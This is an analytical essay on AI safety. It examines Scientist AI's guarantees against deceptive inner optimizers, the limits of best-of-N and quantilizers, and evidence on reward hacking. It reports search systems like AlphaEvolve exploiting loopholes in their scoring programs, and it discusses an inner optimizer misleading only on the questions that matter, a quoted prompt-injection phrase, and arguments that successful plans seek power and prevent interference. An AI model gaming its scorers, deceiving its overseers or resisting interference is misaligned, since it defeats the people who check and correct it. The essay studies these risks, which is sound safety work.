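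An audited choice can still affect people's lives. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will read the answer. An answer of 0.1 or 0.9 would make itself accurate, and 0.8 would also prove accurate, though precariously. Whoever picks one of these numbers makes a decision about her future, and her question gives no grounds for that choice.

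Heitzig argues that it does not help to ask how likely success would be if nobody read the answer, because the person asking will read it. He proposes reporting a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. The rule selects the smallest set that exactly matches the outcomes that could follow if readers acted on all or any part of it. He proves that such a set always exists, and that it shrinks to a single number when the forecast does not affect the event.

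In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, the probability of success is 0.4 if the predictor declines to answer. This is below 0.8, the tipping point between failure and success, so the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated values up to 0.40, and leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. A variant of the rule includes every value that would come true, but it gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90, so the founder learns very little from it. Someone still has to choose between these rules, though only once and in advance. The Scientist AI scaffold releases a single number, so using Heitzig's answer would mean changing its output. The guardrail could use a set more directly, by comparing the set's highest probability of harm with the threshold.

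### The theorem

The main safety result concerns dangerous predictors. Designers first specify a harm, H, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities in this comparison come from the honest posterior.

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Each band contains predictors that are about equally far from the honest posterior. The theorem then uses two quantities:

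- R_shell is the fraction of dangerous predictors in the worst band when the networks have random initial weights.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The dangerous fraction of each band starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The dangerous fraction of every band, and so of any mixture of bands, is therefore at most R_shell × C_bad.

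As an invented example, let R_shell be one in a billion. If training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If the factor is 100 million, the limit rises to 10%, and if it is a billion, the limit is 100%, which is no use. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so the safety case depends on arguments that the product of R_shell and C_bad is small.

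Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor acting as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns. To allow this, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 turns in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

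The paper gives this figure only to convey scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption. A predictor that never learned to recognise slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that blind spot, the dangerous fraction would be about 1%.

An appendix bases the argument on geometry instead of independence. Suppose that a predictor's errors can point in 10,000 directions and that the harm depends on 100 of them. If the errors point in random directions, those 100 contain 1% of the total squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they contain at least 10% is below 10⁻³¹³. But a neural network's errors need not point in random directions, and the paper acknowledges that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can change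 a lot without much increase in its loss.

For C_bad, the argument is that consequence-invariant training receives no signal pointing towards harm. It could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if danger correlated with something that training does respond to, such as gradient size. Researchers could look for such a correlation by comparing predictors with similar losses, and could also search for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, especially as random weights almost never give an accurate predictor to examine.

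| Claim | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The honest posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| Enough training makes unjustified confidence rare | Proved, if the predictor converges to the posterior |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with an informal argument and proposed tests |
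| R_shell is small | Argued from the need for coordinated mistakes |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of a signal favouring harm |
| The guardrail would keep total risk within the limit if the predictor were perfectly honest | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |

The last assumption is necessary because small risks can add up. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds of a harm by just under 0.1. If the effects add, 50 answers could raise them by almost 5, which would take the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 70. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget and dividing it among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

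If the predictor converged to the honest posterior, this last assumption would make the system safe without any claim about C_bad or R_shell. The theorem is meant to cover networks that have not converged, which in practice is every network anyone could train.

### Could an inner optimizer still arise?

Nothing in the proposal prevents training from producing an inner optimizer with its own objective. Bengio and colleagues argue that, to bring about a harmful outcome, the network would have to underestimate harm on many related questions. Those errors would raise its training loss, whatever their cause, if training included enough questions about safety, as the paper requires. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

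But a single objective can determine all of an inner optimizer's mistakes, so they can be coordinated without luck. Networks with random weights almost never contain an inner optimizer, so R_shell may well be tiny. However, C_bad includes how much training makes inner optimizers more common. The toy model by Hubinger and his co-authors suggests that varied tasks favour networks that search, and the Scientist AI predictor has to answer a huge variety of questions. If training favours search, some of the resulting networks might have harmful objectives, even if training doesn't favour harm.

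The design does reduce the training pressure towards search inside the predictor. The Explainer and the scaffold do some of the search outside it, and a network with another objective scores no better in training than one that simply predicts well. Neither point shows that C_bad is small.

An inner optimizer might also answer nearly all questions accurately and mislead only on the few that matter, which would add little to its loss. The paper's main defence is the Explainer. If a false verdict of "safe" has to follow from a series of plain-language statements, either one of the statements will look wrong or their probabilities will contradict each other, and training penalizes such contradictions. The guardrail lacks this check when it answers in one pass.

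It is also incomplete when the Explainer is used. Getting a network to report what it internally represents is an unsolved problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves this problem, because a network may represent things that never appear in its explanations.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only danger from the predictor's own misalignment. It measures risk by the honest posterior rather than by actual outcomes, so it does not cover honest mistakes or hazards that the data fail to reveal. It also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and it applies to a single predictor, not several that interact.

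The paper also excludes deliberate misuse. LawZero acknowledges that its predictor can judge whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access so that members of the public could ask only factual questions, and not questions about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. LawZero expects the system to be somewhat resistant to malicious instructions hidden in text, because it would record "ignore all previous instructions" only as something that someone wrote. An attacker might still corrupt the contextualization software.

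The July paper contains no experiments, and its accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they plan to test each component at increasing scales.

The paper also leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor for later, although it accepts that a scaffold could make the whole system an agent. It requires the results of tools such as web search to go through contextualization, and it allows training to reward a tool-choosing component only for making predictions more accurate.

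*AI Safety* (September 2026) sketches how an agentic version might work. An agentic scaffold proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before the action goes ahead. Other, partly independent controls supplement these estimates. The paper does not test this design. The design also raises a problem for the theorem, whose argument relies on serious harm requiring many coordinated mistakes or very large ones. If an agent proposes a malicious patch, one wrong approval may be enough to cause serious harm.

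## How much can selection add to a fixed predictor?

If the weights stay fixed, any improvement over a single sample must come from how the scaffold prompts the predictor and chooses among its outputs. Best-of-N is the simplest way to choose, and basic probability theory gives a limit on how much it can help.

### The arithmetic of best-of-N

Suppose a predictor writes a correct program with probability *p* on each draw. All N draws fail with probability (1 − *p*)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

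1 − (1 − *p*)^N

If each draw has a probability *p* of 0.02 of being a correct program, 100 independent draws contain at least one correct program 87% of the time. For small *p*, a 50% chance of at least one correct program requires about 0.69/*p* draws. That is 35 draws when *p* is 0.02, and about 693,000 when *p* is one in a million.

An average success rate can make selection look more effective than it is. Suppose the 2% is an average over many problems, and the predictor succeeds 4% of the time on half of them and never on the rest. Then 100 draws solve about 49% of the problems, and a million draws solve only 50%.

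Best-of-N selection also can't make any output more than N times as likely, whatever the selector does. An output can be selected only if the predictor draws it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in N tries is at most N times its chance in one try. This limit applies to disastrous outputs as well as brilliant ones. With 100 draws, an output with a one-in-a-billion chance per draw has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being selected, even if a hostile program does the selecting.

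Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact probability of each output under best-of-N. Their formula becomes simple when every output is individually rare and no two get the same score. If an output scores higher than a fraction *u* of what the predictor writes, selection multiplies its probability by

N × u^(N−1)

With 100 draws, the factor is almost 100 for the very best outputs, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.003 at the 90th. Only outputs in roughly the top 4.5% become more likely.

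The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this moves the system from the original predictor. It takes the logarithm of the factor by which selection made each output more likely, and averages it over the outputs that selection releases. The average of ln *u* over the winners is −1/N, so the formula above gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For 100 draws this is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits, where one bit is a doubling of probability. Each further doubling of N adds only about one bit.

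*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a selector that prefers 1. However many samples the scaffold draws, the probability of a 1 can at most double, so the KL divergence never exceeds one bit, while the expression grows without limit. The expression is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. This condition usually holds when the output is a long program and fails when it is a yes-or-no answer.

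The table shows that returns grow slowly. The last column gives the average quality of the best draw, in standard deviations above the predictor's mean, assuming quality follows a bell curve.

| Draws | Chance of a correct program, *p* = 0.02 | Chance of a correct program, *p* = one in a million | Most the KL divergence can be | Average quality of the best draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.001% | 2.0 bits | 1.5 |
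| 100 | 87% | 0.01% | 5.2 bits | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 8.5 bits | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 18.5 bits | 4.9 |

Going from 100 draws to a million takes 10,000 times as much computation and roughly doubles the gain in quality. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N draws beats a fresh single draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, since the fresh draw is as likely as any other to be the best of all N + 1. This limit is already 99% at 100 draws, and they conclude that fewer than 1,000 draws give a very good balance between winning often and staying close to the original model.

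### Quantilizers rest on the same cap

A quantilizer uses this limit as a safety guarantee. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. Taylor was worried about systems that pursue a stated goal as hard as possible when the goal leaves out something people care about, such as a trading system that makes money even if doing so causes a market crash. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these actions by the stated goal and draws one at random from the top 10%.

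Each action in the top 10% becomes ten times as likely, and the rest become impossible. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. Since no probability grows more than tenfold, the sum can't either, as long as no action has negative harm. For example, if ordinary human plans did £1,000 of unnoticed damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer would do at most £10,000 on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most £100,000.

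A scaffold can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N outputs from a predictor, ranking them, and releasing one at random from the top *m*. This can increase any output's probability by at most a factor of N/*m*. With N = 1,000 and *m* = 100, the limit is 10, the same as for best-of-10. But if quality is normally distributed, the released output averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for best-of-10. This matches Taylor's result that quantilizing is the best strategy for a given limit on expected cost. It requires a hundred times as many draws as best-of-10.

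Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines which differences between an action's score and its true value a quantilizer can tolerate. The guarantee holds no matter how much the score overstates an action's value, but only if there is a limit on how far the score can understate it. Without that limit, large hidden benefits in some ordinary actions could offset large hidden harms in others, making ordinary actions look harmless on average, and selection might keep only the harmful ones.

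Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games. In all three, a reinforcement learning agent trained on a flawed score exploited the flaws, and the quantilizers beat it on the true score. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in one game, but quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation in the other two. These quantilizers were networks trained on the best demonstrations, so the selection shaped their weights, and the experiment is only indirect evidence about selection outside the network.

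Quantilizers also cap how much more likely selection can make an output, but the cap multiplies with each choice, so it limits a single answer far more than a long task with selection at every step, where it means almost nothing. If a scaffold picks the best of 100 options at each of ten steps, each step can make its chosen option up to 100 times as likely. The whole sequence can then become up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as it was under the predictor, even though the scaffold has drawn only 1,000 options in total.

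The cap also multiplies any danger already in the base distribution, such as the chance of predicting a hostile AI. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing a language model gives little advantage. It argues that a stricter filter makes the system both more capable and more dangerous, while the resources required rise much faster than the number of bits gained. A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, and that a base distribution that was unsafe to begin with is a bigger problem than the filtering.

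### How much of the optimization is outside?

We can also use bits to compare how much the selector and the predictor contribute. Suppose a sorting program is 200 characters long and each character carries six bits, so there are 2¹²⁰⁰ possible texts. If 2²⁰⁰ of them are correct sorting programs (an invented figure), a text chosen at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being correct, and finding one takes 1,000 bits of selection. If a trained predictor succeeds one time in fifty, training has supplied about 994 of those bits, and best-of-N supplies the remaining 5.6.

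By this measure, nearly all the optimization in best-of-N is inside the network. This is consistent with the strategy, which claims only to keep optimization towards outcomes outside, because those 994 bits come from training on accurate prediction. But it does limit what people can learn by reading the scaffold, since the selection rule accounts for only the last few bits. A predictor that gives an excellent plan even a 2% chance must already have most of the ability needed to produce one.

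The few bits from selection can still decide whether the released program works, but they can't supply a skill that the predictor almost never shows.

### Search that builds on its own results

A scaffold can get more from the same number of draws by putting good outputs back into the prompt. Suppose a strong program differs from a simple one by 15 changes, and the predictor has a 1% chance per draw of finding each change once the earlier ones are in place. The chance of making all 15 in one draw is 10⁻³⁰, so best-of-N has almost no chance of finding the strong program. If the selector can tell that each change is an improvement, the scaffold can keep the first good one, show it to the predictor, and ask for another. Finding all 15 this way takes about 1,500 draws on average. The weights never change, but selection contributes about 100 bits, compared with about ten for best-of-N with the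 same number of draws. The N-fold cap no longer holds relative to the original prompt, because most draws come from prompts that contain previously selected outputs.

FunSearch, built at Google DeepMind, showed that this can produce new mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired Codey, a language model for code, with a program that scores candidates. They did no training on the problems they were trying to solve. A user writes the scoring program and a skeleton with one important function left to improve. The scaffold then repeats a short cycle:

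1. It picks two of the better versions of the function, sorts them by score and puts them in a prompt that ends with the heading of a third version.
2. The model writes the third version.
3. The scaffold runs it, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score.

The scaffold keeps several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck on one idea. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of these populations and restarts each one from the best program of a surviving population.

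One test was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, such that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The results took about a million samples, and only four of 140 runs on the eight-dimensional problem reached 512, so a researcher would need about 24 runs for an even chance of success. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also contributed by noticing a symmetry in a program that FunSearch had written for a related problem and restricting the search to symmetric solutions. This helped them raise the lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2202, which is still far below the best upper bound of 2.756.

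FunSearch also improved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. With 100,000 items, a standard rule, best fit, used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more than that minimum.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch changed a function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve's tests can run for hours on specialized chips, and its prompts include much more background and feedback. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) reproduces a comparison in which AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. AlphaEvolve also benefits from stronger language models, which FunSearch did not. The last two differences suggest that a better generator can replace a lot of selection, but so much else changed between the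 systems that we can't attribute the saving to the model alone.

The *AlphaEvolve* white paper reports improved algorithms for 14 matrix multiplication problems. One multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. The changes behind the matrix results took 15 mutations, each a modification that the language model made and the scaffold then tested (Google DeepMind, 2025).

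Georgiev and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. In most cases they asked for a program that searches for solutions, rather than for a solution directly. They gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best solution it found. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick tests.

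This moves even more of the search outside the network, but into code that the network wrote. Georgiev and colleagues accept that the search programs may be hard to interpret, though people can still check the resulting mathematical object. Anyone relying on selection being readable therefore has to distinguish the scoring rule, which a person wrote, from the search procedure, which may be as hard to follow as any other machine-written code.

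Their experiments also show how much the result depends on what goes into the generator:

- On a fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one costing 15 to 30 times as much, and beat the published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate solutions.
- Mixing in some calls to a weaker model sometimes beat using only the strong one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.
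- In one geometric problem on a grid with *q* points to a side, AlphaEvolve had to find as small a set as possible. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. When the prompt mentioned that leaving out about *q*^1.5 was possible, it immediately began to find sets of that kind.
- Experts in a problem's field always got much better results than other users.

In November 2025 Georgiev and colleagues judged that AlphaEvolve was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that people hadn't had time to try, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

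Developers have since extended the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Under equal budgets, it also outperformed two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code that computes on encrypted data using Google's AI chips. The scaffold compiles and scores each new program, then returns only the top-ranking correct ones to the database while keeping some variety in features like program length.

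These results don't show what search could do with a pure predictor. The language models behind AlphaEvolve were trained further after learning to predict text, including on ratings and results, so the system shows only what selection can add to a model with fixed weights. A less heavily trained model might need many more samples.

### Can sampling match reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that good outputs become common. For a single problem and a fixed selector, theory suggests that it can't reach outputs that sampling from the original model can't. A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), where *r* is the output's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

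Suppose the reward is 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails. The formula then makes all passing programs more likely by one factor and all failing programs less likely by another. Best-of-N does the same if it breaks ties at random. For the predictor with a 2% success rate, training with β at about 0.17 gives the same distribution as best-of-100. In both cases, 87% of outputs pass, and each passing program is about 43 times as likely as before.

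Sessa and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-N always matches the ideal result of penalized reinforcement learning for a particular reward, which depends only on how an output ranks against the others. Drawing more samples corresponds to a weaker penalty. Beirami and colleagues report that earlier experiments found best-of-N balances score and closeness to the original model at least as well as reinforcement learning does.

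This equivalence concerns the ideal result on one problem, and real training differs from it. A trained network can apply what it learned to new problems, including ones where no selector is available, and it needs only one draw per answer. Developers can also weaken the penalty or repeat the training, moving the network further from the original predictor than any practical number of draws would.

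Reinforcement learning also works poorly when successes are rare. If the predictor solves a problem once in a million tries, training on that problem will almost never produce a reward to learn from. The network can first learn from easier problems, though, and if those skills carry over, it can gain an ability on the hard problem that best-of-N doesn't provide. The formulas don't address whether skills carry over.

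Comparisons between sampling from the original model and training it can easily overstate how well sampling does. A researcher might count a problem as solved if any of 100 samples from the original model is correct, and compare this with one sample from the trained model. Reaching that count in practice would require a perfect selector, as would the early Codex figure of 77.5%.

A scaffold can also choose by the predictor's own probabilities. Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, which can favour a likely first word even if no single continuation of it is likely. Suppose a text begins with "A" 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways, and begins with "B" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. Each "A" text then has a probability of 6%, and the "B" text has 40%. Squaring the probabilities token by token still favours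 "A", at 69% to 31%. Squaring the probability of each whole text gives the "B" text 82%.

Sampling in proportion to these whole-text probabilities needs no outside selector or training, but it takes many extra calls to the predictor because the scaffold has to compare complete texts. Like sampling at a low temperature, it can only favor answers to which the predictor already assigns high probability.

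### What the selector must be able to do

All these gains depend on recognizing good outputs, and the rarer those are, the more accurate the selector has to be. Suppose it accepts every correct program and wrongly accepts 1% of the incorrect ones. If 2% of the predictor's programs are correct, about two-thirds of the accepted programs will be correct. If one in a million is correct, only about one accepted program in 10,000 will be. For an accepted program to have an even chance of being correct in that case, the selector could accept no more than about one in a million incorrect programs.

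When quality is a matter of degree, a weak selector gains much less than a perfect one from the same number of draws. If true quality and the selector's score both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, the average gain in true quality is 0.3 times the figure in the last column of the table above. This selector gains 0.75 standard deviations from a hundred draws, which is less than a perfect selector gains from three, and it gains less from a million draws than a perfect selector gains from ten.

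Search that builds on its own results needs something further. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions for FunSearch to work well:

- An efficient program can score the candidates.
- The score shows degrees of improvement, so that a slightly better program gets a slightly better score.
- The user can write a skeleton with one part left to improve.

Theorem proving didn't suit step-by-step selection in 2023, because it was unclear how to give partial credit for an unfinished proof. A computer can check a finished proof quickly and reliably, so best-of-N still works. But a proof with only the first of 15 necessary changes still fails a pass-or-fail check, so selection can't favor it. Without partial credit, the example that took 1,500 draws would again need about 10³⁰.

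The choice of score can greatly affect the results even when the goal is clear. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would have been a correct score, but Georgiev and colleagues got better and faster results with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which gives credit for near misses. They also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring program.

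Writing a good score can take far longer than the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. People therefore do some of what looks like the machine's search, by repeatedly trying to specify what they want.

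Many important tasks have no selector of this kind. Nobody can quickly score a thirty-year forecast, a research agenda or advice to a government, and people's judgements of such work are only loosely related to its quality. An even chance of getting a one-in-a-million output requires 693,000 drafts, and a person who spent five minutes reading each one would need about 29 years of full-time work. For these tasks, a developer can realistically choose among perhaps ten or a hundred drafts, with a selector that is often wrong, so the result will be little better than what the predictor writes on its own.

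## Which dangers remain when selection is outside?

When selection stays outside the network, training never rewards the network for the effects of its outputs. But the selector still favours some results over others, and a strong search guided by a flawed selector can lead to bad outcomes even if the network has no goals.

### When the selector is wrong

Extra draws improve the released answers less with a weak selector than with a perfect one, and beyond a certain number they may make the answers worse.

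Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their selectors were reward models, networks trained on comparisons between answers to score each one. Finding where such scores go wrong normally takes many expensive human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these choices, optimized answers against a proxy, and then checked the gold scores of the results. The answers came from GPT-3 models that had learned only from text and human demonstrations, so the best-of-N runs come close to external selection from a pure predictor.

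In every case the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method:

- Best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, whose score is set at zero. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which the proxy's flaws reduce it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-N reaches a gold score of 0.83 with 10 draws and peaks at 1 with about 150. The score falls to 0.66 with 60,000 draws and to zero with about 24 million, where the selected answer is no better than a single sample.

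The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better results. A larger answer-writing model started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection. Its score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the proxy overrated its answers by almost the same amount, so a better answer-writing model doesn't make up for a poor proxy.

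External selection was also no safer than training by this measure. As KL divergence grew, best-of-N improved and then deteriorated faster than reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Random error in the selector can't explain the fall in true quality. If independent, normally distributed noise is the selector's only flaw, more selection still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score. For quality to fall, the two must diverge among extreme answers. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the ordinary answers in its training data. A search through thousands of candidates then finds answers that are far too long.

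The experiment has two limits. It uses the gold model in place of human judges, so the results leave out the mistakes people make when judging. The language models were also too weak to manipulate a selector deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, as N grows, the average true quality under best-of-N can follow only four patterns: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, or steady decline. The pattern depends on how true quality varies with the selector's ranking, especially at the top. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, which is too strong because its theorem allows steady improvement.

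An invented example shows how much the top matters. Suppose an answer that scores above a fraction *u* of the predictor's answers has true quality *u*, except that the top 1% consists entirely of answers that fool the selector and have quality 0. The average quality under best-of-N is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1)

The average quality of the selected answer is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.81 for ten and 0.36 for a hundred. With a thousand draws it is almost zero, because at least one misleading answer almost always appears and is selected. The best number of draws is roughly one divided by the square root of the misleading fraction. If only one answer in a million is misleading, a developer can use about 1,000 draws and get an average quality of 0.998. A selector with rarer flaws therefore allows far more selection, but not an unlimited amount.

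More recent tests on real problems showed the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and used a reward model to choose among them. The questions had known answers, so true quality was whether the chosen answer was right. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

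Yu and colleagues propose penalizing unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the scaffold subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward model's score. They also tried selecting by the penalty alone, which picks the most ordinary answer. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws.

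| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline, though it was trained only on grade-school mathematics. But the penalty alone beat the reward model on all three sets, and beat the combination on two. The reward model evidently contributed little, and most of the benefit came from avoiding strange answers. This is a drawback for a developer who wants the one program in fifty that uses the fastest method, because the penalty may discard it for being unusual.

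Other remedies face the same trade-off. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N degrades when N is large, and suggest keeping the selected answers statistically close to those the selector was trained on. Yu and colleagues consider this constraint too conservative in practice. Khalaf and colleagues suggest choosing randomly among the candidates while favouring those with high scores, much as a quantilizer does. In a test where they made the selector wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 answers, a well-tuned version of this rule gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more draws.

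Tuning the rule requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known, perhaps from a stronger judge that takes more resources to run. Without that sample, a developer can't tell where quality peaks, because the selector's score keeps rising after quality starts to fall. The remedy is therefore practical mainly when the selector stands in for a better one that takes more resources to run.

### Reward hacking with frozen weights

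Reward hacking means getting a high score from the selector in ways its designers did not intend. It requires only a flawed score and enough candidates to choose from. People often discuss it as a result of training, but it occurred in the best-of-N experiments above, which did not change the answer-writing model's weights.

Plain best-of-N keeps the problem small when exploits are rare, because it makes any output at most N times as likely. Suppose one in 10,000 of the predictor's draws is a program that passes a sorting speed test by looking up stored answers. Best-of-100 then releases such a program at most 1% of the time.

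Search that builds on its own results is more exposed to exploits. Over 1,500 draws, the same exploit has about a 14% chance of appearing. If it appears, it outscores every legitimate program, so the scaffold stores it and puts it in later prompts. The predictor's next programs are then likely to contain the trick as well. Partial credit makes this kind of search effective, but it also rewards half-built exploits. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve find loopholes in its scoring programs, so this happens in practice, although the language models behind AlphaEvolve were not pure predictors.

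The score can also come from the outside world. For example, a scaffold could send out a charity's letter, record the donations, put the two most successful letters and the amounts they raised in the prompt, and ask the predictor for a third. If letters that exaggerate raise more money, the exaggerations will build up from round to round. Even if each letter is an accurate prediction of what a fundraiser would write after seeing those figures, the loop as a whole still optimizes for donations, much as outcome-based reinforcement learning would.

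The best reply is that people can find and undo this kind of hacking. The scaffold can store every candidate with its score and the earlier candidates it came from, so an investigator can trace a suspicious program back to the sample that introduced the trick. The developer can then delete the program that introduced it and all its descendants, repair the test and resume from an earlier version. The search leaves the predictor unchanged. If training had rewarded the trick, the developer would have no single place to look for it and no simple way to remove it without changing anything else.

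A readable record helps only if somebody reads it. A search may produce a million programs, some of them hard to follow, and a program that exploits a flaw in the test looks like progress on a chart of scores. A developer can find suspicious programs more easily by holding back a second test that the search never uses. If a program's score jumps on the search test but stays flat or falls on the second, somebody should read it. But each time the developer rejects candidates based on the second test, that test becomes part of the selector too, and repeated use will gradually make it less useful as a check.

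### Plans that are dangerous whoever finds them

Rob Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both worked at MIRI, argue that moving the search out of the network doesn't address the main danger, which is in the plans themselves. A plan for an extremely ambitious goal, such as building a technology far beyond what people can build today, has to overcome many obstacles, including people who might interfere. Many effective ways of dealing with obstacles involve gathering resources and power and preventing interference. Most plans that would succeed wouldn't also keep people alive and in charge. On this view, a plan is just as dangerous whether an agent, a best-of-N loop or a lucky guess produced it.

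If the plan is beyond what people could devise, they may also be unable to tell whether it would work as described or what else it would do. A selector that people wrote would share their blind spots. A small-scale test may not reveal the problem, and carrying out the plan in full may leave no chance to correct a mistake.

The first half depends on how the plans are drawn. A predictor writes the kinds of plan that people write, rather than picking at random from all successful plans, and selection then favours the ones that seem likely to succeed. Let *s* be the chance that one draw is a plan that succeeds safely, and let *b* be the chance that it succeeds with disastrous side effects. A selector that recognizes success but can't detect the side effects will release a disastrous plan in a fraction *b*/(*s* + *b*) of its successes, for any N.

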